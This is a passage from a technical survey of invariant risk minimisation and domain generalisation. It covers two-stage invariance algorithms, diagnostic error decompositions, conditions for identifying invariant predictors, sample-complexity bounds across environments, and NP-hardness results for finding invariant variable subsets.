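The two-stage algorithm avoids this problem by allowing negative weights. It first takes half of the data from each environment, multiplies each input by its label, and averages the results within each environment. Apart from noise, the averages are $w_1=\mu_c+\theta_1\mu_s$ and $w_2=\mu_c+\theta_2\mu_s$. It then uses the other half to choose two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, so that the classifier $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$ gives positive examples the same average score in both environments.

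With unlimited data, this constraint requires $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2=0$, which cancels the spurious signal. For example, if $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.5$, then $v_1=-0.5$ and $v_2=1$ leave $0.5\,\mu_c$. The second stage cannot memorise its data because it fits only two numbers. The environments must differ because the method cannot identify the spurious signal if $\theta_1=\theta_2$.

A negative $v_1$ pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer on the examples that produced $w_1$, so the classifier cannot be expected to fit them. It is still accurate on new examples from both training environments, because the guarantee on robust error covers every $\theta$, including the two training values. In this model, an invariant classifier loses the perfect fit to the sample but almost no accuracy on the training distribution.

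Wald and colleagues checked this in simulations with two training environments, which had 800 and 100 examples and $\theta$ equal to 1 and 0, respectively. They compared ERM with IRMv1, V-REx, CORAL, MMD and GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in the worst training environment. With few dimensions, the invariance methods had much better robust accuracy than ERM. As the number of dimensions grew, these methods all reached perfect training accuracy and lost their advantage, and IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM. The two-stage algorithm, which used the V-REx penalty in its second stage, did not fit the training data perfectly and continued to learn robust classifiers.

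They also prove that, when the training data are separable and the loss is logistic, IRMv1's solution approaches the classifier with the largest possible margin as the penalty on the size of the coefficients shrinks to zero. The theorem's margin requirement therefore does not exclude IRMv1.

The Waterbirds experiment used images that combine pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Wald and colleagues trained a linear classifier on random combinations of features from a pretrained network, using 50 to 2,500 combinations. They penalised the gap between the two backgrounds in the share of waterbirds the classifier missed. The penalty reduced this gap until the number of combinations reached about 1,000, when the classifier began to fit the training data perfectly and the penalty no longer reduced the gap. In the two-stage version,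 the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of combinations.

This experiment supports the theory outside the Gaussian model, but the improvement was modest. The second stage reused the training data, so the improvement came from fitting only two numbers rather than from held-out examples.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows only that difficult problems exist. Its conditions on the second environment are restrictive. With 800 examples in the first environment and 100 in the second, it applies only if $\theta_2$ is above about $-0.04$, even at the largest margin it allows. Covering every possible $\theta_2$ would require roughly 4,600 times as many examples in the first environment as in the second. The proof also uses a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as the square of the sample size.

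The theorem also depends on the assumption that signal directions are random, which means the learner knows nothing in advance about which directions are stable. A pretrained network may already represent animals and backgrounds differently, which is the kind of prior knowledge the theorem rules out. Wald and colleagues expect their result to extend to non-linear classifiers but do not prove it.

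LaBonte and Muthukumar's more recent result applies to a non-linear network, but it concerns ordinary training without an invariance penalty and does not depend on a perfect fit. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024), also more recent, proves that overfitting can remain harmless in large linear models under covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the label does not. The proof requires some structural conditions on the new inputs. This result does not contradict the theorem on invariance, because in that theorem the relation between the spurious signal and the label changes.

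von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, give a reason not to respond simply by using smaller models. They define a classifier's stability as the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, so a stable classifier resists small changes to its inputs. Under certain conditions on the data, they prove that a classifier cannot both fit noisy training data almost perfectly and be highly stable unless its number of parameters is around $nd$, for $n$ examples with $d$ dimensions. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 dimensions, that is about ten million parameters. A model with only about $n$ parameters that still fits the data must be unstable. They do not bound the error in new environments, and a classifier can resist small perturbations while still relying on a background.

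### Invariance that stops at the training environments

A model can also lose accuracy on the training distribution for the sake of invariance and still fail to be invariant elsewhere. Yoshida and Slavakis point out that when the training environments are very similar, the IRMv1 penalty can be small in all of them but large in the test environment. Several faults could produce the same poor test result, and Galstyan and colleagues distinguish between them by measuring four error rates with the same trained featuriser.

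| Classifier | Where they measure its error | What an increase over the previous row indicates |
|---|---|---|
| The trained classifier | Training environments | (starting point: poor fit in training) |
| The best classifier for the new environments | New environments | The representation separates the classes less well there |
| The best single classifier for training and new environments together | New environments | Different environments need different classifiers |
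| The trained classifier | New environments | A good common classifier exists, but training did not find it |

For example, if the four error rates were 2%, 5%, 9% and 20%, the last fault would account for 11 of the 20 percentage points. Measuring the middle two rates requires labels from new environments, so this comparison is useful for diagnosis rather than training.

Galstyan and colleagues applied it to a version of Colored MNIST with five environments, each with its own randomly chosen colour for each digit. Most methods, including ERM, made the training environments indistinguishable in the representation, but new environments remained easy to recognise. The error in new environments was usually above 80%. The classes were still separable within each environment, so the representation contained the information about the digit, but the trained classifier did not use it correctly in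 new environments.

The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the representation and the environment. At the right penalty weight, the new environments also became indistinguishable, and the error was 9% in both training and new environments. The other methods had training errors close to zero, so this method lost about nine points of training accuracy but gained much more in new environments. Some of that loss was probably avoidable, since the digits are easy to tell apart without colour. A stronger penalty raised the training error further because the representation started to collapse. Galstyan and colleagues found that larger networks trained with this penalty fitted the training environments better but were less invariant in new ones. This agrees with the concern about overfitting, although it does not test the theorem.

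On the tumour images of Camelyon17, by contrast, the representation became more invariant during training in both old and new hospitals, but worse at separating tumours from healthy tissue in the new ones. This happened even with ERM. Galstyan and colleagues therefore tried a network pretrained on unlabelled photographs, kept its representation fixed and trained only the final classifier.

| Method | Error, validation hospital | Error, test hospital |
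|---|---|---|
| ERM, whole network trained from scratch | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| ERM, fixed representation | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| ERM, fixed representation, no weight decay | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| IRM, fixed representation | 14.7% | 8.1% |

The hospitals were still easy to tell apart from the fixed representation, yet the errors were much lower, so a representation can work well in new environments even when it reveals which environment an image came from. IRM again did no better than ERM. However, the network trained from scratch also had a different architecture and no pretraining, so the comparison changes several things at once. Galstyan and colleagues say that the causal link between invariance and the loss of useful information is unclear, and they studied only two unseen hospitals.

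### How to tell whether a cost is avoidable

A developer can look for an avoidable drop in accuracy by testing on new examples from the training environments. Training loss is a poor guide, because an interpolating classifier fits its training data almost perfectly whichever features it uses. The correlation across models between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy ("accuracy on the line") is no better a guide, since the models may all rely on the same features.

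If people can identify the spurious feature, the simplest test is to remove it. A developer could mask the chest tubes in X-rays and compare a model trained on the masked images with one trained on the originals. If the two are equally accurate on new patients from the training hospitals, ignoring the tubes loses no accuracy. If the model trained on the originals is more accurate, but the gap shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, the gap comes from limited data. A gap that levels off above zero suggests that the tubes carry information the rest of the image lacks, as colour does in the two-bit example. No training method can then close the gap without better stable features, such as a second scan.

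An invariance penalty that is close to zero on the training examples but clearly positive on held-out examples from the same environments is a sign of overfitting. The developer can then use the held-out examples to fit a small final classifier under the invariance constraint, and test it on a further set of examples. If the classifier relies less on the spurious feature and in-distribution accuracy does not fall, the perfect fit to the training examples was keeping the penalty from working, and the loss of accuracy was avoidable.

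Researchers with labels from new environments can also use the third classifier in Galstyan and colleagues' comparison, which is fitted to training and new environments together. If it matches ERM's accuracy in the training environments and also does well in the new ones, the representation already supports a predictor that works in both without losing training accuracy. If it fails on either count, the result is less informative, because a different representation might support such a predictor.

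For methods that hide the environment, the relevant baseline is how well the label alone identifies it. In the example with 90% and 10% positive labels, the label alone identifies the environment 90% of the time. If the labels contain no noise and a separate classifier can identify the environment from the representation 97% of the time, a method could remove some information about the environment without reducing accuracy in predicting the label. Lowering the classifier's success rate below 90% must reduce that accuracy.

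## Whether invariance can be found with few environments and feasible computation

Even when an invariant predictor exists and reduces accuracy only slightly, a developer may be unable to find it. The training environments may be too few or too similar to rule out the wrong predictors, and sampling noise makes it hard to tell whether the exact equalities that define invariance hold. The search may also take too long. More data from the same environments reduces the sampling noise but doesn't solve the other two problems.

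### When invariance extends to new environments

A predictor that is invariant over all environments is also invariant over the training ones, but the converse can fail. To study when the converse holds, Kamath and colleagues describe each environment by a parameter $\theta$, such as the error rate of colour in the two-bit problem, and examine how the joint distribution of inputs and labels changes with $\theta$.

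Even if the distribution changes continuously with the environment parameter $\theta$, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments may not be invariant across every environment. Kamath and colleagues construct a family with $\theta$ between 0 and 1 in which some predictor is invariant for every $\theta$ below 1/4 but not over the whole range. Even infinitely many training environments with $\theta$ below 1/4 would not reveal that the predictor fails to be invariant elsewhere.

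The answer changes if the probabilities are analytic functions of $\theta$, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. An analytic function that is constant on a small interval is constant everywhere, so a relation cannot hold over one range of $\theta$ and fail elsewhere. If the inputs and labels also take finitely many values, almost any two training environments are enough to determine exactly which predictors satisfy the ideal criterion everywhere. The exceptions are coincidences. For example, if the mean label given some feature is $\theta(1-\theta)$, environments at $\theta = 0.3$ and $\theta = 0.7$ both give 0.21, so the feature looks invariant, but nearly every other pair would show that it varies.

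This is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' finding that IRM can need more environments than there are spurious features, because their features are continuous, which allows infinitely many representations and so many more coincidences. For infinite input spaces, Kamath and colleagues' proof requires a continuum of training environments, such as every $\theta$ in some interval. Their proof for scalar IRM requires a continuum even when the inputs are finite, although two environments are enough in the two-bit problem.

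Environments whose mean labels nearly coincide are also a problem in practice. Environments at 0.3 and 0.69, for example, have mean labels of 0.210 and 0.214. With labels of $-1$ and $+1$, telling these means apart takes roughly half a million examples from each environment.

Gu and colleagues study linear regression in which the label is a fixed linear function of some true variables plus noise. Any other variable is misleading here if it correlates with that noise in the pooled data. Their condition, which they call minimal, is that the least-squares coefficients for any set of variables that includes a misleading one differ between at least two environments. With unlimited data, this is enough to identify the true coefficients.

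One of their examples violates the condition. The cause $X_1$ has variance 0.5, the label is $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$ with noise variance 0.5, and the effect is $X_2=sY+\text{noise}$ with noise variance 1. The strength $s$ is 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ alone is $s/(1+s^2)$, which is 0.4 in both. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ gives a mean squared error of 0.5 in both environments, while predicting it from $X_2$ gives 0.8 and 0.2, which also average 0.5. The coefficients and the average training loss are therefore not enough to distinguish the cause from the effect.

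This requires the two values of $s$ to multiply to exactly 1, so it is another coincidence. Comparing the errors as well as the coefficients would resolve it, because the errors, 0.8 and 0.2, differ. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, require both to match. Their condition for identification is therefore weaker, provided that the label noise is the same in every environment.

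### How many environments and examples low error requires

Another line of theory drops invariance and requires only low error. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that environments are random draws from one distribution and that some predictor in the hypothesis class has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in all of them. They seek a predictor whose error is at most $\tau$ in all but a share $\gamma$ of environments.

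The number of training environments needed depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. A predictor class shatters a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some predictor has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every environment in the first part and above $\tau$ in every environment in the second. The dimension $g$ is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For example, if the environments are hospitals and $g=3$, there are three hospitals where a predictor can do well at any two and still do badly at the third.

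The method picks the predictor with the lowest worst-case error over $n$ training environments. With probability $1-\delta$, the share of environments where its error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{g\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

A lower bound nearly matches this, although it applies to a slightly stricter error limit and a slightly larger family of environments. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a dimension of 10 and a failure share of 5% require about 200 environments. Few datasets have that many. However, a looser error limit can lower the dimension, and the dimension is 1 if all the environments are similar enough.

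ERM gives no such guarantee. Suppose one predictor has an error of 30% in every environment, while another has an error of 0% in half the environments and 50% in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is 25%, even if the developer's limit is 30%.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, also drop the assumption that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, and let an adversary choose both. No method can then guarantee low error, so they compare the learner with a benchmark set, which contains every predictor in the class with an error of at most $\beta$ in all $k$ training environments. In any new environment, the learner's error must be at most $\varepsilon$ higher than that of the worst member of this set. They assume that some predictor in the class has an error of at most $\alpha<\beta$ in every training environment.

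Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of labelled examples the learner needs is then

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,k\,\big(V+\log(1/\delta)\big),$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class of classifiers is. The factor $k$ comes from problems in which each wrong predictor exceeds the limit in only one training environment and a single predictor passes in all of them. To find that predictor, the learner has to examine every environment closely.

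A relaxed benchmark also allows predictors that exceed the limit in at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the training environments. The factor $k$ then becomes $1/\gamma$. With 1,000 environments and $\gamma=1\%$, the learner needs about a tenth as many examples. With four hospitals, the result requires $\gamma$ to be at least 1/4, so $1/\gamma$ is at most 4 and the relaxation saves no more than a constant factor.

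The relaxation also weakens the guarantee, because the worst member of a larger set can be worse. It reduces the number of examples needed but not the number of environments, which must still grow with the domain shattering dimension if environments are random draws. In the worst case, a labelled sample from the new environment reduces the number of training examples needed only once it contains around $(V+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which is nearly enough to learn from on its own.

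Neither benchmark excludes a spurious feature that predicts well in training. In the original Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments, so any error limit that admits the digit also admits colour. The guarantee then allows an error of 90% when the colours reverse. An invariance criterion can reject colour because its error rate differs between the two training environments, even though it is low in both.

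Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes a rule for how many examples each environment needs. The number falls towards a fixed minimum as environments are added. The theorem behind the rule is false as stated. It implies that, given enough examples, a single predictor trained on the pooled data does as well on average as the best separate predictor for each environment. But if two environments have the same inputs and opposite labels, the separate predictors can be perfect while any single predictor is wrong half the time. The proof reverses an inequality where it compares the single predictor with the separate ones.

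### Exact invariance in a finite sample

Kamath and colleagues use three two-bit environments, $(0.25, 0.1)$, $(0.25, 0.2)$ and $(0.25, 0.3)$, to show how sampling error affects an exact criterion. With the exact distributions, both IRM and scalar IRM select the invariant predictor $0.5\,X_1$. To imitate sampling error, they shift the environments slightly to $(0.245, 0.105)$, $(0.255, 0.195)$ and $(0.251, 0.302)$. Deviations of 0.005 in the digit's error rate are typical with 7,500 examples per environment. The table gives the mean label when each bit is 1, calculated from these error rates.

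| Environment | Digit, exact | Digit, perturbed | Colour, exact | Colour, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.8 | 0.790 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.490 | 0.6 | 0.610 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.4 | 0.396 |

The mean label given the digit now differs between environments, so the ideal criterion rejects the digit as well as colour. For predictors of the form $uX_1+vX_2$, the scalar IRM condition gives one equation per environment. With the exact distributions, any two of these three equations imply the third. After the perturbation this is no longer true, and the only common solution is $u=v=0$, so scalar IRM returns the constant zero. In a real sample the proportion of positive labels would vary too, so even a constant predictor would fail the ideal criterion.

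In this case, a tolerance of 0.1 keeps the digit and rejects colour, because the digit's mean labels differ between environments by at most 0.02 and colour's by almost 0.4. But if there were only two environments, with colour error rates of 0.20 and 0.21, colour's mean labels would also differ by 0.02. No tolerance could then reliably separate the two features at this sample size.

The tolerance should shrink as the sample grows, but it has to stay above the sampling error. Similarly, Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing IRMv1's penalty weight with the sample size, but they do not specify a suitable rate. They expect that raising the weight without limit on a fixed sample will lead away from any good invariant predictor.

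### Why the search is hard

A developer who knew the exact distributions would still have to find the invariant set of variables, and 40 variables have more than a trillion subsets. Gu and colleagues prove that no efficient method can do this in every case unless P = NP. They show that it is NP-hard to decide, from the exact variances and covariances in two environments, whether any subset of the variables has the same non-zero least-squares coefficients in both. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time, which most researchers believe is false.

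The proof translates a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a regression problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$v_1$ or $v_2$ or not $v_5$", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Each clause has three terms, so there are eight ways to set them, and seven make the clause true. Gu and colleagues create one regression input for each of these seven ways in each of $k$ clauses, plus one input that acts as a counter, which gives $d=7k+1$ inputs in total.

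In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1 and covariance 1 with the label. Regressing the label on any subset of the inputs therefore gives each input in the subset a coefficient of 1. A subset is invariant exactly when all its coefficients are also 1 in the second environment.

The second environment encodes the formula. Two clause inputs have covariance 1 if they conflict, either because they belong to the same clause or because they give opposite values to the same logical variable. Otherwise their covariance is zero. Every clause input has covariance $\tfrac12$ with the counter. For all the coefficients to be 1, each selected input's variance and its covariances with the other selected inputs must add up to its covariance with the label. Gu and colleagues choose the remaining numbers so that this requires

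$$5d+(\text{number of conflicts})+\tfrac12\,[\text{counter selected}]=5d+\tfrac12$$

for each selected clause input, and

$$5d+\tfrac12\,(\text{number of clause inputs selected})=5d+\tfrac12k$$

for the counter. The bracket is 1 if the subset includes the counter and 0 otherwise. Conflicts come in whole numbers, so the first equation forces the subset to include the counter and no conflicts. The second forces it to include exactly $k$ clause inputs. Inputs from the same clause conflict, so there must be one from each clause, and together they must assign consistent values. Such a subset exists only if the formula has a solution.

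### Hardness when the answer is unique

The translation gives exactly one invariant subset for each solution of the formula. A formula with a single solution therefore becomes a regression with a single non-trivial invariant subset, which satisfies the identification condition above. 3-SAT stays hard even when the formula is promised to have at most one solution, although the proof uses randomisation. A fast algorithm for the identifiable case would therefore solve every problem in NP with high probability, so the difficulty does not come from choosing among many invariant subsets.

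NP-hardness alone does not show that the search takes exponential time, because an NP-hard problem could still have an algorithm whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

An approximate answer can be just as hard to find. In the constructed problems, every coefficient of an invariant predictor is 0 or 1, so rounding a close enough approximation gives the exact answer. Gu and colleagues measure error as the squared distance between an algorithm's predictions and those of the nearest non-trivial invariant predictor, relative to the mean square of the label. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below $1/(20d)$, where $d$ is the number of variables. For 1,000 variables that is only 0.00005, but a finer construction raises the limit to $d^{-\epsilon}$ for any fixed $\epsilon>0$, and a smaller $\epsilon$ makes the limit fall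 more slowly as $d$ grows.

More data cannot lower this limit, because it applies even when the distributions are known exactly. Finding a sparse predictor is also NP-hard in general, but the lasso (least squares with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients) is fast, and its error still shrinks as the sample grows.

These are worst-case results about choosing among given variables in a linear model. They do not show that the problem is hard on real hospital data or directly cover neural networks that learn their own features.

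### Searching in practice

Assuming more structure can avoid this hardness. For example, the regularised estimator of Gu and colleagues needs only simple calculations if the invariant variables are uncorrelated with one another. Other methods assume that environments differ only by shifts added to the inputs, which lets them solve equations instead of searching. However, the data may not show whether that assumption holds. But the problem remains NP-hard even if the covariances among the true variables are the same in every environment, or if each variable is correlated with only a few others.

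Zhang and colleagues keep the search over subsets but organise it with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For a subset $S$, let $\beta^{e,S}$ be the least-squares coefficients in environment $e$ and $\nu^{e,S}$ the mean squared error. They score the subset by

$$I(S)=\sum_{e<f}\omega^{e,f}\Big[\|\beta^{e,S}-\beta^{f,S}\|^2+\rho\,(\nu^{e,S}-\nu^{f,S})^2\Big],$$

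where the weights $\omega^{e,f}$ add up to 1 and $\rho$, with a default of 1, sets how much differences in error count. Their estimator minimises the pooled squared error plus a multiple of this score and a charge for each selected variable.

Each variable has a switch, set to 1 if the subset includes it and 0 if not. If the solver allows fractional switches, the problem becomes convex and easy to solve, and its minimum is a lower bound on what any real subset can achieve. The solver fixes some switches and computes this bound with the rest left fractional. If the bound is no lower than the value of the best subset found so far, the solver can discard every subset with those fixed settings. A developer who stops the search early still knows how far the current answer could be from the best one.

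In simulations, Zhang and colleagues compared this solver with a heuristic that adds or removes one variable at a time. The two had essentially the same estimation error at every problem size tested, but the heuristic was much faster. The exact solver's running time rose rapidly with the number of variables, and starting it from the heuristic's answer reduced the time only modestly. The exact solver's main advantage is therefore its certificate.

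Another simulation had ten variables (one cause, one effect and eight of pure noise) and 500 examples in each of two environments. Zhang and colleagues made the effect's coefficient almost identical in both environments, at about 0.5, while its mean squared error was about 1 in one and 1.5 in the other. An earlier method that compares only coefficients often selected the effect. This design favours a score that also compares errors.

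The same simulation included Bayesian invariant prediction, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, and it too had limited success. The method calculates how probable it is, given the data, that each possible set of variables is the invariant one. According to Zhang and colleagues, its exact version has to go through every subset, and its faster approximations are not guaranteed to find the best one.

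When there are too few environments to identify all the causes, Zhang and colleagues use the same solver to find, for each variable, the most invariant subset that excludes it. If even that subset is clearly not invariant, every invariant subset must contain the variable, so it is a cause. With 30 variables, this takes 30 searches rather than a billion tests, although each search can still be slow. In large samples, the probability of reporting any variable that is not a cause stays below a chosen level.

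This test can find causes that the method of Peters and colleagues misses. Suppose that $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$ and $X_2=X_1+U$, where the variances of $X_1$ and $U$ are 1 and 4 in one environment and 4 and 1 in the other. Regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ alone gives a coefficient of 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. The earlier method fits one pooled regression, with a coefficient of 0.5, and its residuals happen to have the same distribution in both environments. It therefore accepts $X_2$ alone as well as $X_1$ alone, and because these two sets share no variable, it identifies no causes.

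Comparing errors has the same drawback as V-REx when some environments have noisier labels. In the regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues, where the noise variance is 10 or 20, the cause $X_1$ has mean squared errors of 10 and 20, while the effect $X_2$ has errors of about 0.95 and 0.98. With $\rho=1$, the invariance score is 100 for $X_1$ and about 0.001 for $X_2$. The estimator therefore selects the effect over the cause at every penalty strength, and an exact solver would certify that choice as optimal.
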